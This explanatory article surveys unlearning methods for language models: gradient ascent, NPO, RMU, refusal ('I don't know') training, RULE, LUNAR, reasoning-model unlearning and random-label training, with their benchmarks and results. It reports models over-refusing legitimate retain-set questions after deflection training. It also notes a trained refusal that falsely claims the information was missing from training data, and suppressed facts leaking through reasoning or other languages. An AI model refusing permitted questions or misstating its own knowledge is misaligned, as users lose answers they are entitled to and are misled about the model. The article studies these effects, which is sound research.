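# Deflection and random-label training for unlearning in language models

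## What forgetting means and how loss-based methods pursue it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, some of what it learned. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who in 2015 described systems that could forget chosen data quickly and completely. Early work was mostly a response to privacy law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Large language models added more reasons for unlearning, because they can reproduce passages from copyrighted books, repeat private facts about obscure people and answer questions that would help somebody build a weapon.

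The most straightforward way to make a model forget a text is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. Doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers adjust the finished model instead. Loss-based methods raise the model's prediction error on the unwanted text. Deflection methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or to refuse, and random-label methods train it towards arbitrary or false answers. Any of these can make a model stop giving an answer, but it is much harder to determine whether the answer is gone from the weights (the billions of numbers that training sets).

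### Prediction and loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The World Health Organization was founded in", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "1948". Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $\theta$ for the weights. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

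$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes the true continuation more probable by minimizing the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

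Unlearning adds two collections of text. The forget set $F$ holds the examples or facts that the model is meant to unlearn, and the retain set $R$ holds those on which it should keep its performance. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", give the general form that most training-based methods share:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

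The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary prediction loss on $R$ or a penalty on the distance between the new model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Two meanings of removal

Suppose the training data $D$ includes the forget set. The retrained model is the one that the same training procedure produces from $D$ without $F$. On the older definition of removal, an unlearning method succeeds if nobody can tell its result from a retrained model. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the comparison is between two distributions of possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the exact version as equality of the two distributions and the approximate version as a limit on the distance between them.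 One popular limit comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much a computation may reveal about any single record. With $M_U$ for the unlearned model and $M_R$ for the retrained one, it requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

$$\Pr[M_U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M_R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[M_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M_U \in S] + \delta$$

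where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. At zero the two distributions coincide.

A model that meets this standard may still know many facts that appear in the forget set. If the forget set is one encyclopedia article on the World Health Organization (WHO), and a thousand other pages in the training data mention that the WHO was founded in 1948, the retrained model will still give that year, and so should a correctly unlearned model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that, by this definition, unlearning should leave the model unchanged if it would have predicted the forget set just as well without training on it.

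Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from the fact instead of the document. They ask whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ stand for the answer, treated as something that could have come out either way, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information between them is zero:

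$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, the weights can carry at most one bit about the answer, and removal means that they carry none. If the founding year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Someone who inspected every weight with any tool could still only guess between the two years. Deeb and Roger confine the definition to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is why the example uses adjacent years. Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real network, so they estimate it by checking whether further training on other forgotten facts brings the answer back, which it mostly did.

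The two definitions agree when the forget set is the only source of the fact. The retrained model's weights then cannot depend on the answer, so a method that matches retraining exactly also brings the mutual information to zero. But deleting one WHO article among a thousand can satisfy retraining equivalence while the weights keep the full bit of information about 1948. Setting every weight to zero destroys all information about the WHO but fails retraining equivalence, because no training run would produce that model. Mutual information is the better guide to whether a model still holds a fact, and removal in that sense means that the weights no longer carry information about the fact.

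The other possibility is suppression, in which the weights still carry the information but the model does not express it under ordinary questioning. A suppressed model may match a retrained model on the tested prompts but differ from it on others. The mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ stays above zero even though replies to plain questions reveal nothing about $Y$.

Whether someone needs the data's influence removed or only needs the model to refuse certain questions depends on what other people can do with the model. A person who invokes the GDPR's right to erasure wants the data deleted, and Ren and colleagues expect that compliance may require strong guarantees of removal. A developer who publishes a model's weights also needs removal, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further or read its internal states. Yoon and colleagues add a commercial case, in which a company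 trains a model without permission on mathematical reasoning written by a rival's model and later has to undo it. If the model only refused the specific questions in that dataset, it would keep the improved reasoning ability that the company took the data to get.

A company that serves a model only through its own interface has an easier task. If the concern is that users will see certain text, keeping that text out of the replies may be enough. It may not be if customers can fine-tune (train further) the model, as some providers allow.

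### What the benchmarks compare

The choice of definition shows up in the benchmarks, because only some of them include a retrained model.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on 200 fictional authors that GPT-4 invented, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since the authors appear nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones serves as the retrained reference. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on a "truth ratio", which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true one. A statistical test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models across the forget set, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. A pass doesn't show that the two models are the same, because the test compares only one statistic. It may also miss a modest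 difference when the forget set is two authors, who supply only 40 questions.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions; an earlier version had 4,157. The benchmark has no reference model retrained without the hazardous data, and unlearning counts as successful when accuracy is near 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

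*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses facts that models learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It includes 13,131 probes about 200 famous people, and more than half of the probes are adversarial. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget or retain texts for training and no retrained model for reference.

Unlearning researchers use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check whether unlearning has damaged a model's other knowledge. This check does not require a retrained reference model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes the test's 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

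### Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO

Loss-based forgetting raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It minimizes the negative of the usual loss,

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the forget set. The hope is that if descending on these examples put the knowledge in, climbing back up will take it out.

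Training on $L_{\text{GA}}$ has no natural stopping point because $\log p$ has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of "1948" from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, a change no user would notice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show the consequence in a toy classifier. After the classifier stops predicting the forgotten label, the gradient on that label's weights stays about as large as the input, so the weights keep moving. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model gets the answer right.

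A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training steps that achieve no further forgetting still damage its other abilities. Fluency suffers early, because gradient ascent treats all the tokens of a forget-set sentence alike. Ren and colleagues give the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", where the sensitive part is the year. Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for many other sentences.

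Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. On TOFU, gradient ascent quickly drove the model's general usefulness to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because the score compares the model with one retrained without the forgotten data. Asked about an author missing from its training data, a retrained model makes up a fluent, wrong answer, while the collapsed model produces gibberish. With two authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the peak would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurs.

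Overshooting leaves a different kind of trace. If a model gives "1948" a far lower probability than "1947" or "1949", anyone who compares the three can infer the answer, so by the mutual-information standard the fact is still in the model.

Gradient difference adds the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

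Maini and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and drew one random retain example for each forget example. Deeb and Roger tuned $\lambda$, and for their main results accepted only settings under which the model lost at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain set. The retain term helps, particularly when the retain set contains sentences built like the forgotten ones, since those repair the damage to shared phrases. But it does not bound the forget term from below. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent produced an answer that trailed off into "running running running" after two passes over the forget set, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

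Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues took it from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a rejected reply and drops the preferred one. With $p_0$ for the original model and $\beta > 0$ for a setting chosen in advance, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

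The 1 inside the logarithm makes the difference. As $p_\theta$ falls towards zero, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. The gradient is the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ with an adaptive weight on each example:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[W\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + p_0(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

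At the start, $p_\theta$ equals $p_0$ and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ drops to 0.18 when the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. Examples that the model has already stopped reproducing therefore contribute almost nothing to the update. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $W$ stays near 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

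Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting values much more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent in a simple case, logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, rather than in proportion to the number of steps as it does under gradient ascent.

On TOFU the gain was large. With 10 authors to forget, only the NPO variants passed the forget-quality test. With 20, only NPO with a retain loss both passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. When the retain loss was weighted more heavily, it passed even with 90 per cent of the authors in the forget set. Its replies typically kept the form of the true answer but got the details wrong, much as a retrained model's would. These results are good evidence that NPO imitates a retrained model's answers on facts learned in a brief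 round of fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about facts from pretraining and no direct evidence about the weights.

The usual comparison method outside this family is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, rather than on its output. RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on forget-set text, so that later layers receive noise, and keeps them close to their original values on ordinary text. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent.

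### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

None of these methods has been proven to match retraining in a language model, and Yoon and colleagues think the field should stop writing as if some had. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence on a precisely specified forget set. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as likelihood suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training on a replacement fact as knowledge editing. They classify IDK fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", as alignment because it makes the model follow a policy about what to say.

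Their best argument is that a common scoring method rewards refusal. Many papers measure forgetting by ROUGE, the overlap in wording between the model's reply and the true answer, and treat lower scores as better. A retrained model guesses, and its guesses share some words with the true answer, so it scores above zero. A model that refuses everything scores close to zero, so aiming for the lowest score leads away from the retrained model's behavior. Some later papers use TOFU without its retrained reference, which removes the feature that made it informative.

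Yoon and colleagues also consider the reply that a model only needs to stop answering. They accept this when the aim is to control what users see, but not when the data's influence must be removed or the forgetting must survive later changes to the model. A more practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to have something to compare against. They propose naming a substitute, such as a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it was trained on the data, or making a more modest claim. That seems right whichever definition of forgetting one adopts.

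Researchers seem unlikely to agree on what "unlearning" means. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the opposite usage, calling retraining equivalence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, given only some examples of it. Their reference is a model trained without any instance of the concept, including instances that are not in the forget set. WMDP is a standard case of unlearning under their definition but not under Yoon and colleagues'. Their distinction explains some confusing results. For example, researchers have found that after gradient ascent or NPO, a model may stop producing the exact forgotten answer but still produce paraphrases of it. The method has plainly failed if the aim was to remove the concept, but that is much less clear if the aim was to undo training on a particular string.

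Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended, and "I don't know" training, incorrect labels and RMU as suppression-intended. Other papers classify the same algorithms differently. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) puts gradient ascent under "suppression-based" methods, alongside refusal-based and counterfactual ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning from behavioural suppression, through weakened representations, to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

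Ren and colleagues conclude that a method's intended effect is a poor guide to its actual one. After reviewing attacks that recovered supposedly removed material, they judge that gradient ascent behaves like suppression in practice, since the model still distinguishes forget-set questions from others and answers them incorrectly. They know of no theory that guarantees true removal from a language model and no conclusive test for it, because training spreads each piece of knowledge across many entangled weights. They also suggest that suppression is enough for many commercial products, as long as the forgotten material stays out of the replies under the expected conditions of use. When a model's weights are public, those conditions include further training by outsiders.

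## Training a model to deflect questions

Gradient ascent and NPO make a model stop giving an answer but don't specify what it should say instead. With a deflection objective, the developer chooses a replacement, such as "I don't know" or a refusal, and trains the model to give it using gradient descent, the same method that taught it the facts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this "targeted" unlearning because the output is chosen in advance.

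### IDK fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues introduced the simplest version with TOFU in 2024. They compiled about 100 ways of not answering, such as "I'm not sure" and "That's a mystery to me as well." They left each forget-set question unchanged and replaced its answer with a random reply from the list.

Suppose the forget set includes the invented author Carmen Montenegro. TOFU's original fine-tuning pairs the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" with "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." IDK fine-tuning pairs the same question with a stock reply such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one." If the training works, the model gives a stock reply instead of naming the genre, and it still answers questions about authors in the retain set.

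With $I$ for the list and $r$ for a reply from it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F,\; r\in I}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both terms are ordinary prediction losses. The first makes refusals more probable after forget-set questions, and the second keeps the true answers probable after retain-set questions. Neither can fall below zero, so training has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent.

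The words "Historical Fiction" do not appear in the forget term. Training lowers their probability only indirectly, because raising the probability of a refusal lowers the total probability of all other replies.

### Preferring the refusal to the answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) brings the true answer back in. It is the kind of preference optimization from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO. Here the refusal $r$ plays the preferred reply and the true answer $y$ the rejected one. With $p_0$ again for the original model, define the margin

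$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first logarithm measures how much likelier the refusal has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the true answer. The loss falls as the margin grows:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

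Differentiating shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent moves against this direction, so it makes the refusal more likely and the true answer less likely. The second effect comes from gradient ascent on the true answer's loss, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. DPO with refusals therefore combines deflection with a loss-based term. If it removes a fact more thoroughly than IDK fine-tuning does, the loss-based term may be the reason.

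The loss also depends only on the margin. Training can reduce it by making the true answer much rarer, even if the refusal hardly becomes more common. Maini and colleagues tried DPO on TOFU and found it unstable and hard to optimize, which is why they settled on the plain IDK loss. (Confusingly, they called that loss "preference optimization".)

### Why refusals spread

The main practical problem with deflection is that the model starts refusing questions it should answer. A question about Carmen Montenegro's genre and a question about another author's genre may differ only in the name, so training the model to refuse the first tends to make it more likely to refuse the second.

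Yuan and colleagues observed this on TOFU's 10-author task. During IDK fine-tuning, the overlap between the model's replies and the true answers fell at nearly the same rate on the retain set as on the forget set, because the model was refusing most questions in both. This happened even though training used the ordinary retain loss throughout.

They argue that this loss protects against a different kind of damage from the kind deflection causes. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of true answers, including those to similar retain questions, and the retain loss raises the probability of the retain answers again. Deflection barely changes the probability of the true answer by their measure, which scores each word given the words before it. Instead, another reply becomes more probable than the true answer, and the ordinary retain loss has no term for that reply.

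Their remedy, the answer-preservation loss, compares the two replies directly on retain questions:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R,\; r\in I}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The loss is close to zero while the true answer is much more probable than the refusal, and it grows as the refusal catches up. Its gradient is

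$$\nabla L_{\text{AP}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[W\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(r \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Each step lowers the probability of the refusal and raises that of the true answer, and the adaptive weight $W$ scales the size of the update. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is 0.01 when the true answer is 99 times as probable as the refusal, 0.5 when the two are equally probable, and 0.99 when the refusal is 99 times as probable. The loss therefore barely changes the model while it answers normally and corrects it more strongly as it drifts towards refusing. The loss resembles DPO with the roles reversed, but it needs no copy of the original model for comparison.

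Yuan and colleagues tested the combination on real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew well. They chose 20 people to forget, used 20 others as the retain set, and measured the side effects on a further 20. With the ordinary retain loss, the model's utility score on that last group fell from 0.61 to zero. With the answer-preservation loss it was 0.53, and the model withheld the forgotten answers about equally well. (The utility score is a harmonic mean, so it drops to zero if any one component does.)

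The protection extends only to what the retain set covers. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, still fell from 51 to 34 per cent, though the ordinary retain loss lowered it further, to 25 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA's short questions too closely resemble the forget set. In another experiment, they had the model unlearn TOFU's fictitious authors in nine successive batches, until only a tenth remained. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors, but its performance on general knowledge collapsed. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this.

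### Learning when to refuse by reinforcement

Fine-tuning trains the model to copy a given reply, whereas reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes itself and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *RULE* to teach a model which questions to refuse and which to answer.

The method begins with a short round of IDK-style fine-tuning, because a model that almost never refuses would give reinforcement learning too few rewarded refusals to learn from. For the next stage, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite forget-set questions with a different name, for example turning a question about Stephen King into one about J.K. Rowling. The model should answer these boundary questions, although they are as close as possible to the forget set.

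The reward for a reply $y$ to a question $x$ has two halves in either case. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{reward}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12[\,y \text{ is a refusal}\,] + \tfrac12[\,y \text{ names the subject}\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is a forget question} \\[4pt] \tfrac12[\,y \text{ is not a refusal}\,] + \tfrac12[\,y \text{ resembles the original answer}\,] & \text{if } x \text{ is a boundary question} \end{cases}$$

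A refusal that names King gets the full reward, and a generic "I can't help with that" gets half. The program detects refusals by matching replies against a list of templates. It measures how closely a reply resembles the original model's by how much their wording overlaps.

Zhang and colleagues ran RULE on the RWKU benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested which parts of the method mattered. In the table, the forget score measures how much of the true answers the model still gives, and the neighbor score measures the same for related people it should still discuss. An automated judge rated how natural the replies to forget questions were.

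| Version | Forget score (lower is better) | Naturalness | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| Full RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without the initial fine-tuning | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without proper boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

The last row shows the same over-refusal that Yuan and colleagues saw. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions from another person's forget set, the model refused nearly everything. So two quite different training procedures both had to explicitly discourage the model from refusing the questions most like the forgotten ones.

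RULE used about 12 per cent of the forget data and 8 per cent of the retain data that the competing methods used. The gradient-ascent and NPO-type methods in the comparison all had higher neighbor scores than RULE, between 75.1 and 81.4, but they forgot much less. On forget questions, RULE's reward checks for a refusal and a name, but it doesn't penalize a reply that declines to answer and then reveals the fact.

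### Redirecting activations towards a refusal

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) changes a chatbot's internal activations on forget-set questions so that they resemble its activations on prompts it already declines, such as requests for harmful help or questions about countries that don't exist. The rest of the network should then produce a refusal without having to learn one.

The method first collects reference prompts that the model already declines. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which they composed with GPT-4. They ran the reference prompts and the forget set through the original model and recorded the activations $a_0(x)$ at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the "unlearning vector":

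$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{ref}}\big[a_0(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[a_0(x)\big]$$

Training then shifts the forget-set activations by this vector and holds the retain-set activations where they were:

$$L_{\text{LUNAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\|a_\theta(x) - a_0(x) - c\,v\big\| + \mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\|a_\theta(x) - a_0(x)\big\|$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the size of the shift. It comes from the restatement of the LUNAR formula in *TULIP* (2026). The original formula is equivalent to setting $c = 1$.

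The basic version changes only one weight matrix, the down-projection that produces the output of the chosen layer's feed-forward block. Since the matrix acts linearly on its input, finding the best new weights is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Gradient descent usually takes less compute for a large model, because the exact solution requires inverting a big matrix.

Harmful reference prompts could make the model decline for the wrong reason, such as calling a question about a contract unethical. To avoid this when choosing the layer, Shen and colleagues scored each candidate by how closely the resulting replies resembled a plain statement that the model lacks the information, minus how closely they resembled refusals on grounds of harm.

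LUNAR moves forget-set activations towards a region where later layers already produce a coherent refusal, whereas RMU turns them into noise. LUNAR therefore depends on the model's existing ability to refuse, a limitation Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

Examples from Shen and colleagues show the benefit of LUNAR's added complexity. One question from PISTOL, a benchmark built around fictitious entities, asks for the effective date of a contract between two companies. A model trained with NPO gave a wrong date. One trained with DPO replied "I'm not sure what you're asking", which suggests that the question was unclear. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the effective date of the contract and named both companies. Shen and colleagues call this "controllability", meaning that the model says it cannot answer, and does so coherently and in a way that fits the question.

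Shen and colleagues' main score is less convincing as a measure of forgetting. It combines how much wording a model's replies share with the forgotten answers and how much they have lost from the retained ones, and lower is better. On PISTOL with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and DPO 22.8, while a model retrained without the forget set scored 34.1. Because LUNAR easily beats the retrained model, the score cannot measure resemblance to retraining. They describe the goal as imitating a retrained model that openly states that it cannot answer, but the retrained model in their example invented a date.

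### Reasoning models

Deflection gets harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning can contain a fact that the answer leaves out.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a version of TOFU to study this. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through similar questions about real authors, and then had GPT-4o write reasoning in the same style for TOFU's fictional ones. After fine-tuning a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the result, they compared three ways of training it to deflect:

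- **Direct IDK** replaces the reasoning with "I don't know" and the answer with "I don't know".
- **Answer IDK** replaces only the answer. The original reasoning stays in the example, but the loss ignores it.
- **Reasoned IDK** replaces the reasoning with a plausible attempt that grows hesitant and ends in uncertainty.

Each model's overall score is the average of three scores from 0 to 1, which measure general utility, forgetting in the final answer and forgetting in the reasoning. Higher is better for all of them.

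| Method | Utility, 1% task | Answer forgetting, 1% task | Reasoning forgetting, 1% task | Average, 1% task | Average, 5% task | Average, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct IDK | 0.6949 | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.4818 | 0.4210 | 0.3860 |
| Answer IDK | 0.6790 | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.5597 | 0.4737 | 0.3292 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.6037 | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6045 | 0.4758 | 0.4002 |

Answer IDK is the clearest case of suppression. The model leaves the facts out of its answers, but its reasoning still contains nearly all of them. Answer IDK would rank best of the three methods on the 1 per cent task if only the answers were evaluated.

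Yoon and colleagues recommend Reasoned IDK, which had a substantial lead on that task. However, it had the lowest utility of the three methods at every forget-set size, and its lead over Answer IDK almost disappeared when the forget set grew to 5 per cent of the authors. At 10 per cent it also scored below gradient ascent applied to the reasoning alone, which averaged 0.4547. These figures come from one model and synthetic reasoning, so they are stronger evidence for the need to train on the reasoning than for any ranking of methods. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reached the same conclusion with RMU, which removed sensitive information from final answers but not from the reasoning that led to them.

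Yoon and colleagues then changed how the models generated text without changing the weights. The ZeroThink setting forced the reasoning segment to be empty, and LessThink filled it with a short remark to the effect that the model could answer without much thought. For most unlearning methods, the overlap with the forgotten answers fell more slowly under these settings than under normal reasoning, and it sometimes ended up higher. By the fourth pass, the model trained with Direct IDK seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the true ones when it skipped or shortened the reasoning.

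This likely happened because the training had tied the refusal to the usual sequence of reasoning followed by an answer, and an empty reasoning segment breaks that sequence. Whatever the mechanism, the weights must have held the answers all along, because nobody had retrained the model or given it the facts again.

*CiPO* (2026) argues that training a model towards Reasoned IDK's templated "I don't know" becomes unstable because the template is so unlike the model's normal output. It also points out that the model's reasoning can mention the facts it was meant to forget before it refuses. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, give an example of such a leak from a model unlearned with the R-TOFU approach. When asked what inspired the fictional author Kalkidan Abera, the model named one of her books in its reasoning and then answered the question.

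Maccoby and Wang's own system leaves the weights untouched. A small classifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning as the model writes it. When the classifier finds a leak, the system cuts the text at that point, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. In their tests, the system produced a coherent refusal to every forget-set question. The method from *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, which scrambles the activations behind sensitive reasoning, left the model unable to finish a coherent train of thought on at least 95 per cent of those questions. They describe their system as mitigation rather than deletion, because the original model remains intact.

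Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, use written reasoning for a different problem, deciding which questions to refuse. For each forget-set item, they had advanced reasoning models write an explanation that identifies the knowledge to withhold, followed by a suitable refusal. Training on the explanations is meant to help the model recognize rephrased questions. In one example, a model trained with NPO withheld a fact in English but gave it in Spanish. Liao and colleagues also include a gradient-ascent term to make the removal more thorough, so their method is a hybrid like DPO.

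### The case for deflection

The strongest practical argument for deflection is that a developer knows what the model will say. Loss-based forgetting doesn't control what the model says instead. Liao and colleagues show an NPO-trained model answering a biology question with an endless string of line breaks, which a user would take for a malfunction rather than a decision to withhold an answer.

Imitating a retrained model isn't obviously better than deflecting for people who want their data deleted. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o assess a retrained model's replies to TOFU's forget-set questions, it judged 74 per cent of the replies to be hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. If the questions were about a real person who had asked for deletion, users might believe the inventions and repeat them. The person might then have to disclose the true facts to correct them, a problem the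 model would avoid by answering "I don't know".

Despite these advantages, deflection doesn't count as unlearning under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues give in their position paper. They classify IDK fine-tuning, DPO with refusals, and LUNAR as forms of alignment.

A refusal is also more honest than an invented fact, because it makes no false claim about the subject. It can still make a false claim about the model. TOFU's list of replies includes "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is untrue of every question in the forget set. *CiPO* warns that if a model refuses consistently, an adversary can notice which questions trigger the refusal and work out what the developer wanted the model to forget.

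## Training a model on random, uniform or false answers

An ordinary wrong answer is less conspicuous than a consistent refusal, which can reveal the questions a developer wanted the model to forget. Training a model towards wrong answers began in image classification, where the model chooses from a short list of possible answers.

### Random labels for images

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, credit the random-label objective to Golatkar and colleagues, who published it in 2020. To make a classifier forget cats, the developer gives each cat picture a random label from the other classes, then fine-tunes on these pictures together with correctly labelled ones from the retain set. With $\mathcal{Y}$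 for the list of classes and $\tilde y$ for the random label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \tilde y \sim \text{Unif}(\mathcal{Y}\setminus\{y\})$$

As in IDK fine-tuning, both terms are ordinary prediction losses. Averaging the first term over the random draw shows what it trains the model to do. With $C$ classes, it becomes

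$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

which is lowest when every wrong class has probability $1/(C-1)$ and the true class has none. With ten classes, a network that reached this minimum would give each wrong class 11 per cent. Anyone could then identify a cat as the picture that the network never calls a cat. Real training stops well short of the minimum, but the objective does push in that direction.

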